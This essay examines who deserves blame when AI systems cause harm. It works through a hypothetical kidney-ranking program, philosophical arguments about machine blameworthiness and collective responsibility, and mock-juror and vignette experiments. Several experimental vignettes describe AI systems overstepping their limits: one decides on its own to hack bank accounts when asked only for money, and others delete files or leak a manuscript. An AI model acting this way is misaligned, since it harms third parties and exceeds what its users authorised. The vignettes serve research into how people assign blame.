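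In the first study, a software company's AI system rejected Taylor's job application. Some participants read no explanation, some read that she lacked experience, and others read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. In the second study, a hospital's system classified Taylor as a non-critical patient although she had symptoms of a heart attack. The explanation given was either that she had no existing medical conditions or that she was a woman. After eight hours, she received medication in some versions of the story and died in others. The third study added stories about kidney failure and an African American patient whom the system classified as non-critical because of race.

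The table shows how average blame differed from the version with no explanation.

| Study and type of explanation | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hiring, ordinary | −0.57 | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| 2. Hospital, ordinary | −0.58 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| 3. Hospital, ordinary | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| 1. Hiring, discriminatory | −0.07 | +1.74 | +1.16 |
| 2. Hospital, discriminatory | +0.10 | +0.70 | +0.32 |
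| 3. Hospital, discriminatory | +0.13 | +1.00 | +0.28 |

None of the changes after an ordinary explanation was statistically significant. The largest were falls of just over half a point in blame for the machine in the first two studies. The 2022 argument predicts the opposite, and the falls did not recur in the third study. Discriminatory explanations significantly increased blame for the developer in all three studies, by between 0.70 and 1.74 points, but significantly increased blame for the user only in the hiring study. Compared with no explanation, they made almost no difference to blame for the machine.

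Harm also increased blame, most of all for the hospital. In the second study, Taylor's death raised average blame for the hospital from 4.40 to 5.16, for the developer from 4.16 to 4.63 and for the machine from 3.15 to 3.75. The third study found increases of 0.82 for the hospital, 0.45 for the developer and 0.80 for the machine.

Lima and colleagues suggest that people may hold each party responsible for what it controls. On this account, developers control how a system reaches and explains its decisions, and users control where it can do harm. Blame for the machine depended much more on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who thought so also blamed the developer slightly more, which does not support the fear that blaming a machine will shield its makers. But this is only a correlation, and some participants may have been more inclined to blame everyone.

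One part of the third study tested a case close to that of a verdict-trained machine. Some participants read that the system had learned from past decisions about which patients to treat first, without explicit rules from its developers. This description had no significant effect on blame. It also barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had, so it was a poor test of whether they would excuse a developer who lacked control.

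Baum and colleagues argue about who deserves blame, so these results about whom onlookers blame don't refute them. The results do suggest that onlookers care about what an explanation reveals, not whether there is one. Participants who learned that a system had used sex or race blamed the people who built it. A company that expects this has a reason to prefer a bland explanation to a frank one. If the kidney software's maker can choose, it will probably be tempted to say "ranked first on overall priority" rather than "ranked first for being younger".

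The studies also leave out the person this view is about, someone in the coordinator's position who reads the AI system's reasons and then accepts or rejects its recommendation. In their stories, the organisations let the system decide. Schneider (2023), in a master's thesis called *The blame game*, comes closer by asking people about decisions that a manager and an AI system made together. Participants blamed the manager more than the AI, and whether the AI was explainable made no significant difference. This evidence is weak, and an older experiment did find an effect. Lima and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. If the same were true of coordinators, explanations would lead onlookers to blame them less just when, according to Baum and colleagues, they had become fully responsible.

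## The view that the machine or the people who taught it share the blame

The software and the residents are also candidates for blame, because the software put the 30-year-old first and learned to do so from the residents' choices. Blaming either need not excuse the company, the hospital or the coordinator, since several parties can be to blame for one death.

### Disapproving of a machine

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) argues that some present or near-future AI systems can deserve a limited kind of blame. On this view, it can be fitting to disapprove of a machine and think badly of it because of what it did. Philosophers call this kind of blameworthiness *attributability*. The paper does not claim that a machine can deserve punishment or owe anyone an explanation.

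Suppose Abegail steps on your foot because somebody pushed her, and Babila steps on it because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts just as much either way, but only Babila's act expresses ill will. You can fairly call her cruel, but you learn nothing about Abegail's character from what happened.

The main example is a taxi driver called Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He cannot drive around the man, stopping would delay him, and nobody is watching, so he drives over the man. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and information, does the same thing. We condemn Travis because he is indifferent to the man's life. If that indifference is enough to make Travis blameworthy, it is hard to see why Tesber would not be blameworthy too.

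An obvious objection is that a car cannot literally be indifferent, because it cannot care about anything. Altehenger and colleagues reply with a theory from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who hold that caring about something means wanting it for its own sake. On this theory, people are blameworthy if they acted because they wanted something bad for its own sake or lacked a desire for something good.

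Whether a machine can want anything depends on what a desire is. On one common theory, wanting something is being disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed this way towards profit. Arpaly and Schroeder prefer a theory on which wanting something is treating it as a reward that you learn from. For example, Ella smiles when Louis gets a dance step right, which makes him more likely to repeat it. He wants people to smile at him because his brain treats smiles as rewards. Many programs also learn from rewards. A third theory ties desire to feelings of pleasure and displeasure, which might rule machines out, but Altehenger and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what a system needs to feel.

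Arpaly and Schroeder also have to show that Tesber ran the man over *because* it lacked a desire not to kill. Only some absences count as causes. We can say that crops failed because the rain did not come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth. They explain the difference by saying that the rain could easily have come. In the same way, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, and it would then have stopped. A dog could not easily have acquired such a desire, so a dog that bites someone is not blameworthy.

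This test makes Tesber blameworthy partly because other people could easily have built it differently, which sounds more like a reason to blame those people. The test also fits Travis badly. If he were so hardened that he could not easily have turned out any kinder, his lack of concern would no longer count as the explanation of what he did, yet he would seem as ruthless as ever.

### Whether the designers' influence is an excuse

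The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä object that robots are like people manipulated into doing wrong. Because engineers give a robot its goals and the robot cannot get rid of them, Hakli and Mäkelä think it is never fit to be held responsible.

Altehenger and colleagues have two replies. If Hakli and Mäkelä mean that making a robot suffer for what it did would be unfair, the two sides do not disagree, because attributability does not require anyone to suffer. If they mean that we cannot even disapprove of the robot, they are mistaken about how disapproval works. If evil neuroscientists had made Travis ruthless, he would still be ruthless, even if punishing him might be unfair.

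The second reply is convincing, but only because this kind of blame requires so little. The dead patient's family may want compensation, an apology or an explanation, and showing that the software deserves disapproval would get them none of these.

The argument also probably does not cover the kidney software, because it suits a system that chooses how to reach a goal much better than one that only ranks. Tesber compares ways of reaching a goal and picks the most efficient, whereas the kidney software adds up points and does not represent what happens to the patients afterwards. If the software ever wanted anything in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, it wanted to match the residents' recorded choices, and only while the company was training it.

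### The demand for a grasp of moral reasons

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that responsibility requires more than desires. He accepts that even a thermostat can count as a very simple agent, since it registers the temperature, has a target and acts to reach it. But he thinks only a moral agent can be responsible, meaning one that can judge its own choices right or wrong and let those judgements guide it. It must also have the relevant information and control over its choices. Many animals pursue goals, but we do not hold them responsible because they cannot make such judgements.

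List sees no reason in principle why a future robot could not be a moral agent, but Tesber, as its inventors describe it, would not qualify. Altehenger and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that machines can make moral judgements. They and List could therefore agree on everything Tesber can do and still disagree about whether to blame it.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to recognise a moral reason. Williams (2022), in *Can Machines Be Morally Responsible?*, notes that some think reason alone is enough, while others think a moral agent also needs feelings such as compassion. On the second view, a machine that feels nothing would resemble a psychopath, although some philosophers hold psychopaths responsible if they understand moral claims. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think the main obstacle to holding a machine responsible is that responsible agents must be aware of their own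 actions, which many people assume requires some form of consciousness.

Williams doubts that consciousness is necessary for recognising reasons. For example, we may hold an employer responsible for hiring decisions that result from an unconscious assumption that people of a certain race are less hard-working. This example is weaker than it looks, because the employer is a conscious person who could notice the pattern, feel ashamed of it and try to change, and that may be why we blame them.

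### Whether copying verdicts shows such a grasp

Learning from moral judgements instead of profits does not necessarily make a verdict-trained machine a better candidate for blame than Tesber, because a learner can reproduce correct answers without knowing what makes them correct. A pupil might notice that the answer to every exercise in a chapter is the larger of two numbers and get full marks without learning any arithmetic. If the kidney software learned that the residents usually chose the younger patient, it is in much the same position.

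A tester could change one fact at a time and see whether the ranking changes. It should change if the older patient now gains more years, or if two patients of the same age differ in how much they gain, but not if only a patient's file number is different. The kidney software with the error in its units would fail the first of these tests, because it gives almost no weight to benefit.

Passing would not prove much either. A one-line program that always gives the kidney to whoever would gain more years would respond perfectly to benefit, but nobody would think it understood why a longer life matters.

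Better evidence would come from how the machine handles a reason that nobody had prepared it for. Suppose the hospital promised the 60-year-old a kidney last month and then gave it to someone else by mistake. A person who understands promises would see that this might matter now. The kidney software has nowhere to enter a promise, so it cannot take this into account. A system that accepts ordinary language could be tested this way. The result would be stronger evidence if the system also used the promise sensibly in other cases, recognised when the patient had released the hospital from it, and revised an earlier ranking that ignored it.

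When the residents give only verdicts, the results are harder to interpret, because a tester has no record of the residents' reasons to compare with those results. Good agreement with the residents is therefore poor evidence that a machine grasps moral reasons. The kidney software fairly clearly does not grasp them. It remains open whether more capable systems do, and the answer depends on wider tests and on whether feelings or consciousness turn out to be necessary.

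### What blaming a machine could achieve

People might have reasons to blame a machine even if it is not blameworthy. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what blame does for us and how much of that it would still do if we blamed a machine.

Blame plausibly cannot hurt a machine that has no painful experiences. Altehenger and Menges do not see this as a loss, because they do not think it is good to make the guilty suffer in this way. Blame might still change the machine's future behaviour. Engineers could treat complaints as a reason to reprogram the system, or the system could learn from them directly.

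Altehenger and Menges are more confident about uses of blame that do not need a response from its target. We still condemn slaveholders who died long ago, partly to remind one another what we will not accept. If a robot waiter served white customers first, a customer who objected aloud would show the others whose side they were on. Blame also helps us decide whom to rely on. After a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a football stadium and injured two spectators, a donor might reasonably have given the organisation less for a while. Altehenger and Menges think users can revise their reliance on an AI system in much the same way.

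In the kidney case, blaming the hospital would serve most of these purposes better. If the family tells the hospital that the ranking was unjust, they protest, show other patients what they stand for, and start a conversation in which the hospital can answer. We can also stop relying on the machine without blaming it, as we would with a broken weighing scale.

Altehenger and Menges acknowledge that blaming a machine may distract people from the real culprit. They reply that this is only one consideration, that sometimes there is no other culprit, and that sometimes people need to respond before they can reach the culprit. The last point applies to the customer in the restaurant but not to the family, who can reach the hospital. Misplaced blame may not harm the software, but it can harm the family if the hospital stops listening to them.

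A machine also does not become blameworthy just because everyone else has an excuse. List makes this point about groups, arguing that it may be bad if nobody is responsible for some harm, but that does not show that a group is responsible for it. In his work on AI, he suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. For software that adds up points, only the second option is realistic.

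### The case for giving respondents a share

The residents are people with moral views, so none of these doubts about machines applies to them. Their choices helped cause the ranking in a different way from the hospital's electricity supply, because the residents were answering the company's question about whom to save.

Some designers also justify following such answers by appealing to democracy. Procaccia told The Outline that the Moral Machine program showed how democracy could help machines make ethical decisions. He accepted that "democracy has its flaws" and that his project looks promising only to people who think democracy is the right approach. Voters who choose a cruel policy bear some responsibility for it. If the residents' choices give the software authority as votes do a government, the residents should presumably bear some responsibility for its decisions too.

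### The size of one person's contribution

The residents might answer that each of them made almost no difference. Suppose 300 residents had voted directly on whether to favour younger patients, and 210 had voted yes. If any one of those 210 had voted no, the other 209 would still have won. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, no one is responsible for the result, even though 210 people wanted it.

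List thinks this shows that making a difference is the wrong test. He suggests asking whether a person's vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to produce the result. Here 151 votes were enough, and any group of 151 yes-voters would have fallen short without any one member. By this test, each of the 210 yes-voters contributed to the result.

Having made only a small contribution is therefore a poor excuse. But List applies the test to people who contribute voluntarily and *knowingly*, and many respondents do not know what their answers are for. A resident choosing between imaginary patients might not know that a hospital would use the answers to rank real ones. Even a resident who knew this might not have guessed that a choice between two ordinary patients would help decide a case in which the younger patient had less to gain.

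The comparison with democracy also fails because the residents never voted on the company's rule, which none of them may have held. They also answered questions about other people. Iyad Rahwan, who created the Moral Machine, had found in earlier research that most people approve of self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers to save others, but would rather not ride in one. Visitors to a website can recommend a sacrifice without expecting to make it, unlike voters, who usually have to live under the laws they help to pass.

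### A volunteer, a paid worker and a panel member

List says that individual members can be responsible for what an organised group does if they knowingly and voluntarily carry out its decisions, authorise them, or design how the group makes them. These roles are useful for comparing different kinds of respondents.

An anonymous volunteer, such as a visitor to the Moral Machine, has none of these roles. The volunteer answers freely and can leave at any time, but does not approve the final program or decide how anyone will use it. Answering carelessly is at most a small fault if the website looks like a game.

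A paid annotator, like many of the people whose judgements went into Delphi, has some duty to do the job properly. Clicking at random is worse when somebody is paying for considered answers. But annotators may need the money, may have to follow their employer's instructions and may never learn which product will use their work. They are more responsible for the quality of their labels than for what a hospital does with them.

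A member of a citizens' panel could be much more responsible than the volunteer. Suppose the hospital invites 20 residents to spend several weekends on its priorities. It tells them that their decision will govern real transplants, lets them question doctors and shows them how the software would rank some unusual pairs of patients, including a 30-year-old with 4 years to gain and a 60-year-old with 9. If they then approve the software, they have authorised the ranking much as a company's directors authorise its policies, and those who voted in favour share the blame if it was wrong. If the hospital only collects their verdicts and fits a model to those verdicts after they go home, they are not much more responsible than the volunteer.

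So being paid matters less than knowing how the hospital will use the answers and having a chance to reject the result. The donors, drivers and staff who answered questions for the food charity in Pittsburgh probably resembled the panel more than the volunteer, because they had a stake in the decisions.

People can also be to blame for the attitude behind a verdict, whatever anyone does with the verdict. A resident who always puts homeless patients last out of contempt deserves disapproval for the contempt, even if the company throws the answer away. But being to blame for contempt is different from being to blame for a patient's death.

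### When a majority's reasons contradict its verdict

Even if the residents were all informed, careful and free of prejudice, their collected verdicts could still be impossible to justify. Suppose three of them, Ada, Ben and Carla, consider whether a patient should have priority for a kidney. They agree that a patient should have priority if and only if the patient urgently needs a transplant and would benefit enough from it.

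| | Urgent need? | Enough benefit? | Priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three residents is consistent, but their majority votes are not. All three accept the rule that a patient who needs the kidney and would benefit from it should have priority. In separate votes, each decided two to one, they find that the patient needs the kidney, that the patient would benefit from it, and that the patient should not have priority.

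List and Pettit (2002) call this a *discursive dilemma* in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had noticed it in contract cases heard by several judges, where the defendant must pay only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The court can take a majority vote on each question and work out the verdict from the answers, or it can let each judge reach a verdict and count those. The two methods can give opposite results. Ada, Ben and Carla would give the patient priority by the first method and refuse it by the second.

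A company that collects only verdicts sees just the last column of the table. It has therefore chosen the second method, perhaps without knowing there was another. Its data contain two refusals and one approval, so the software learns to refuse, and the data do not show the conflict.

Now the patient's family asks why the patient was refused the kidney. The hospital might say that the patient did not need it urgently enough or would not have benefited enough, but each reason was rejected by two of the three residents. Ben and Carla could each defend their own refusal, but each would have to deny the other's reason. Even a perfect record of how the software reached its decision would not supply a reason that most of the residents accepted.

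### Why a better voting method does not solve it

List and Pettit prove that any method of combining judgements that meets three modest conditions will, in some cases, lead the group to contradict itself, fail to accept what follows from its own judgements, or leave a question unanswered. The method must work for any combination of individually consistent judgements, treat all members alike, and base the group's answer to each question only on the members' answers to that question, using the same rule for every question.

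A group can avoid contradicting itself by giving something up, and List and Pettit describe several ways of doing so. The hospital could let one person decide, but then it would no longer be following the residents. It could instead require a larger majority, and with three questions, more than two-thirds agreement on each would guarantee that the group never contradicts itself. But exactly two-thirds of the group of Ada, Ben and Carla agree on each question, so this rule would leave all three questions undecided when the hospital still has to allocate a kidney.

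The hospital could also settle need and benefit first and let those answers determine priority, as some courts might. The patient would then get the kidney for reasons that most residents accept, although most of them opposed the result. In a more extreme case that List describes, a court must answer yes to three questions before it can hold a defendant liable. Each of three judges answers no to a different question, so none of them thinks the defendant is liable. But each question gets two yes votes, so a court that used this method would find the defendant liable against the view of every judge.

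Discussion could also bring the majorities into agreement with one another. If Ben persuaded Carla that the patient's need was urgent, she would support priority too. But people may still disagree after talking, and the residents who judged pairs of patients never met.

Settling the reasons first and discussing them are the two most promising remedies, and a company that records only verdicts can use neither.

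### Who can answer for the result

List thinks a suitably organised group can be responsible for what it does, in addition to the responsibility of its members. A court that decides each question separately can give reasons for its verdict even if no judge agrees with that verdict, because the court has adopted those reasons as its own. On this view, someone who wants the verdict explained should ask the court rather than its individual judges.

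This does not work for the residents, because they are not an organised group. List cites the philosopher Virginia Held, who pointed out in 1970 that an organised group, unlike a random collection of people, has a method for deciding together. The residents have no such method, and the company chose the one it applied to their answers. The residents resemble the pedestrians in another of List's examples, who are caught in a stampede that none of them planned. A citizens' panel could do better if it were organised to vote on need and benefit, publish both results and accept the priority that follows.

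Not everyone accepts that groups bear responsibility of their own. Pettit worries that holding only individuals responsible will leave a "deficit in the accounting books". Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, argues that cases like the discursive dilemma leave no such deficit. In the kidney case, both sides could point to the individuals at the company who decided to ask only for verdicts and the managers at the hospital who decided to rely on them. List would add that the company and the hospital can be responsible as organisations.

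List also suggests that a powerful organisation should have to show that it can be held responsible before it is licensed to operate in a high-stakes field. A hospital that wanted to rank patients by software might then have to show that someone could give reasons for the rankings. If it had asked Ada, Ben and Carla, it could truthfully tell the family that most of them said no, but that would not explain why the patient should have been refused. The hospital would have to choose a reason itself and defend it, even against the residents who had rejected it.

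## Whom people blame in experiments

Philosophers who argue about responsibility for machines often guess how other people would react. Sparrow thinks we usually balk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. Danaher expects people to pick a scapegoat if they want to punish somebody and nobody deserves it. Researchers have tested guesses like these by giving people short stories about a harm and asking how much each party is to blame. The results give some idea of whom a family or a jury might blame for the kidney patient's death, but they cannot settle who deserves the blame.

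### People and machines in the same position

In the simplest experiments, participants read about the same act done by either a person or a machine. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues used a story about a runaway train in a mine. Four miners on board will die when the train hits a wall, unless somebody at a switch sends it down a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Some participants read that a repairman was at the switch, and others read that a robot was.

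In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) summarise this experiment and a 2025 report by Malle's group on thirteen studies. In such dilemmas, people mostly thought that the human and the robot ought to do the same thing, but they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing and letting the four miners die. They seem to sympathise with a person who can't bring himself to kill someone, but not with a robot. This difference in blame may not carry over to the kidney case, where doing nothing isn't an option, because refusing the kidney to one patient means giving it to the other.

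Studies of driving have produced conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car and both made a mistake. Participants blamed the system less than the person. Matija Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations they tested.

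Lima and colleagues ran two experiments on bail decisions that asked about several kinds of responsibility. They recruited about 200 Americans for each experiment and used the records of 100 real defendants in Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. In the first experiment, an AI program or a human judge advised another judge on whether to grant bail. In the second, the program or the human made the decision. Each participant read eight cases and rated statements, including one that the decision-maker "should be blamed" for violating the defendant's rights.

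Participants rated humans and programs similarly on blame, causing the outcome and owing compensation. But they thought the humans had more authority, more of the necessary skills and more of a duty to protect defendants or prevent further crimes. This is strange, because lacking the skill or the duty to do something is normally an excuse for not doing it. Part of the explanation may be that participants didn't blame either humans or programs much. Blame and liability were the kinds of responsibility they assigned least.

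Participants agreed most strongly that the person or program that advised on or made a decision should justify it. They expected a program that made the decision itself to do this about as much as they expected a human judge to. The kidney software would probably not meet this expectation, because nobody recorded the residents' reasons.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's thought experiment about an autonomous aircraft into an experiment. They analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is an experienced human called Woods in one version and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other. Participants rated the moral responsibility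 of the pilot and of the general from 1 to 7.

People in all three countries held the AI pilot responsible to some degree, but less than the human pilot. The AI pilot's average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to the middle in Japan. People also held the general more responsible for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human pilot. These differences roughly cancelled out, so the average rating for the pilot and general together was about the same in both versions.

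These results count against Sparrow's guess about how people react, though not against his view of how they ought to react. They fit Danaher's expectation that people will look for someone to hold responsible when a machine does harm. Kneer and Christen infer that people want retribution in such cases, but they did not ask participants whether anyone should be punished. Their story also leaves out the aircraft's designers, so participants who thought the designers were responsible could express this only by giving higher ratings to the general or the machine.

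### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing different things. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) got opposite results from two versions of one story. In the first, a man called Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100, giving the system an average of 74 and Brown 50. In the second, the AI system tells Brown to generate money quickly, and he decides to hack the accounts. Other participants gave Brown an average of 94 and the system 26.

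People blamed the human who hacked the accounts more (94) than the machine that did the same thing (74). Yet someone who saw only the first version could report that people blame machines more than humans. The answer depends on whether we compare two parties within a story, as Awad did, or the same role across two stories, as Kneer and Christen did.

Researchers also ask different questions. Lima and colleagues found that people held AI programs less responsible than humans in terms of duties, but found no difference in blame. A journalist could use the word "responsible" to describe either result.

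The setting may also matter, so a result about cars or bombers may not hold for a hospital. Carro and Lagnado cite a study of mental health care in which people blamed humans and AI to a similar degree, and another in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision.

Malle and colleagues have also proposed a general account of blame, the Path Model, which helps to explain why small changes in a story matter. In this model, people first ask whether someone caused the harm, and then whether that person did so intentionally. If the harm was intentional, people consider the person's reasons. If it was not, they consider whether the person had a duty to prevent it and whether the person could have done so.

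Nguyen and colleagues tested part of this model by asking people to divide the fault for accidents involving AI. In 381 pairs of parties, both had caused the harm unintentionally, but one had a greater duty or ability to prevent it. That party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of the pairs, compared with about 58% expected if each participant's percentages were shuffled at random. The model was much worse at predicting when two parties would receive roughly equal fault.

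If people judged the kidney case in this way, how much they blamed the company would depend largely on what they knew about its testing. A company that could have found the problem by testing the software on one unusual pair of patients had both the duty and the ability to prevent the harm. The residents helped cause the ranking, but they could not check the finished software, so the model predicts that people would blame them little.

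### When the machine chooses its own means

Carro and Lagnado varied how much their AI system decided for itself. In one version, a malicious user named Brown orders it to hack a bank. In another, he asks only for money, and the system chooses to hack the bank. In a third, he mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the system decides on its own to seek money and influence. In a later experiment, they repeated the first two versions but added a developer.

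The table gives average blame from 0 to 100.

| What participants read | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the system to hack | 87.2 | 47.1 | – |
| Brown asks for money, and the system decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.8 | – |
| The system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | – |
| Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had released the system despite knowing the danger | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
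| Brown asks for money, the system decides to hack, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

People blamed Brown less and the system more when the system chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. The machine's independence only partly explains the shift, because Brown also went from ordering a crime to making a harmless request, and people would probably blame him less for that anyway.

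The kidney software is hard to place on this scale. The hospital set the goal of ranking patients as the residents would, and nobody wrote the rule that put the 30-year-old first. In that respect, the case resembles the version in which Brown asks only for money. But the software only added up points, and the coordinator could have rejected the result, so participants might see the software as much less independent than the system that robbed a bank.

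In the last version, the developer received more blame than the user, Brown, or the AI. Blame for Brown fell from 49.7 in the version without a developer to 36.4, while blame for the AI fell only from 73.8 to 68.5. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human reduces blame for the first human but not for the AI.

This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference for Brown only just reached statistical significance (p = .044). If the change of story had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The difference for the system was not significant, but this does not show that the developer affected Brown more than the system. Carro and Lagnado tested that directly and found no significant difference between the two falls.

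The figures also come from separate experiments with different participants, and the stories differed in more than the presence of a developer. In the later story, Brown goes grocery shopping and leaves the system running, although the developer expects users to supervise it. This should, if anything, have made people blame him more. When Brown ordered the hacking himself, people blamed him about equally with or without a developer in the story.

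Another of their experiments suggests that blame for Brown can also fall when the extra party is not human. The AI system was split into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown again asked only for money, and blame for him averaged 28.2, even lower than when the story included a developer. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame others without blaming Brown less. They may blame each party less when a story includes more of them, though in this experiment the two parts of the machine received about as much blame as the undivided system.

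Participants thought that the developer who had discovered the danger in testing was better able to foresee the harm than the one who had not tested properly (80.8 versus 61.7), yet they blamed the two about equally. This fits the common view that ignorance is a poor excuse when it is your own fault. If the kidney company never tested its system on an unusual pair of patients, it should not expect people to blame it much less because the result surprised it.

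Carro and Lagnado go further, saying their results run counter to the responsibility gap because participants still held humans responsible when the AI acted independently. But the developer was careless or worse in both stories, whereas Matthias's gap concerns makers who took reasonable care. To test whether people see a gap in such cases, the experimenters would need a story in which the developer tested the system thoroughly but still missed the fault.

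### When people learn that engineers programmed the robot

Chen and Xie used the runaway train scenario again to test whether people judge a robot differently when they think about the people who made it. In August 2025, they divided 1,002 American adults into four groups. One group judged the repairman and another judged a robot, with no mention of programmers. A third group judged the same robot but read that the company's engineers had programmed it. The fourth group judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train.

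Each participant said whether it was permissible to divert the train, killing one miner to save four, and whether the party they were judging should do it.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| The repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| The robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, after reading that engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming it this way | 62.9% | 65.3% |

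People judged the repairman and the unexplained robot alike, but they were less willing to approve of the sacrifice when the engineers were mentioned. The four groups differed significantly on both questions (p = .034 for permissibility and p = .006 for what should be done).

In pairwise comparisons, approval was about 9 percentage points lower for the programmed robot than for the unexplained robot (p = .029), and 8 points lower for the engineers than for the unexplained robot (p = .053). Only the first difference meets the usual .05 threshold for significance, but the two are almost the same size, so the threshold is a poor reason to treat the first as real and dismiss the second. With roughly 250 people in each group, the true difference for the programmed robot could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 17 points.

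The evidence is stronger on what people think should be done. The share who thought the robot should divert the train was 10.4 percentage points lower for the programmed robot than for the unexplained one (p = .008), and the share who thought engineers should program it to do so was 13.4 points lower (p = .001). But neither share differed significantly from the repairman's. On this question, the evidence that people judge a programmed robot more strictly is clearer when the comparison is with an unexplained robot than when it is with a human.

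Chen and Xie suggest two reasons for the effect. First, an engineer who programs a robot to sacrifice one person for four sets a policy for every future case, whereas a repairman makes a single terrible decision. Second, people may object to giving a machine such decisions at all, and mentioning its programmers reminds them that somebody chose to do so. Participants' written explanations somewhat supported the second reason. About 12% of those who judged the programmed robot objected that robots are not moral agents, compared with about 8% of those who judged the unexplained robot. A language model sorted these explanations, and Chen and Xie treat the results as tentative.

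Both reasons apply to the kidney company. Its software sets a policy for patients nobody has met yet, and some people would object to letting software rank patients however well it did so. But the experiment does not show that people would blame the company more than a doctor who made the same choice, because Chen and Xie did not ask about blame. People can think an act is wrong and still excuse the person who did it, perhaps because that person was frightened or misinformed. Some participants' judgements differed even between the two questions that Chen and Xie did ask. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should be done anyway.

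The results show that mentioning programmers makes people stricter about what both machines and humans may do, although a majority in every group still approved of the sacrifice. They do not show that it moves blame from machines to people, because no one divided blame between the robot and its engineers.

### When jurors can no longer blame the machine

A jury in the United States may have to divide the fault for an injury into percentages, but it cannot give a share to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the fault that people would otherwise assign to the system. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories. In one story, an AI system deletes business files that the victim had not backed up despite two emails recommending it. In another, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to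 an AI system, which later leaks it.

Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that provides it). The researchers then told them that the system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide 100% among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one of them. The rate varied by story. Participants assigned the system some fault in about 40% of answers about a leaked manuscript, but in fewer than 10% of answers about a harmful weight-loss plan. The amount of fault they assigned was only very weakly related to whether they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel.

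Participants also disagreed about whether a system's mistakes were its own fault. One gave the system 65% of the fault for the deleted files, because it had not checked with anyone, and thought the company deserved no separate blame. Another gave the system a smaller share of the fault for leaking the manuscript because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". The second participant's reasoning would also apply to a machine trained on human verdicts, because its designer decides what it learns from.

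Nguyen and colleagues say that fault *leaks* if it moves from the AI system to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. How often this happened depends on what we compare a participant's second answer with. For example, three participants who judged the case about a leaked manuscript all began by giving 40% of the fault to the deployer, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI system and 10% to the victim.

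If the deployer should answer for everything the system does, it should take on the system's 15%, which brings the deployer's share to 55% and leaves the others unchanged. But a participant might think that the system should be left out and the other three shares kept in the same proportion. Those shares added up to 85%, so each must be divided by 0.85 to make the new total 100%. The victim's share rises from 10% to about 11.8%, the deployer's becomes about 47.1% and the user's about 41.2%.

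| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer takes over the system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If every share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Second answer of participant P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer of participant P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer of participant P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

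P167 moved all the system's fault to the deployer, so there was no leak by either standard. P099 gave the victim 2 points more than before and the user 6 points more. This is a leak if the deployer should have taken on all 15 of the system's points, but not if every share should have grown in proportion. P033's answer is a leak by both standards, and the deployer ended up with less fault than when the system also had a share.

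Across the experiment, participants gave the AI system some fault in 97 answers that passed the checks, counting each participant's answer to each story separately. By the first standard, fault leaked in 71 of these (73%). The second standard can't be calculated for the two answers that had given the system all the fault. Among the other 95, fault leaked in 26 (27%) by that standard. Some answers, such as P033's, count towards both figures, while others, such as P099's, count only towards the first, so it is a coincidence that the two percentages add up to 100.

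Differences of this size can matter to a victim. Suppose the manuscript's author lost $100,000, and the law reduces compensation by the author's own share of fault and makes each of the others pay only for their own share. The deployer would pay $55,000 under P167's answer, $47,000 under P099's and $30,000 under P033's. If the user had no money, the author would receive only the deployer's payment.

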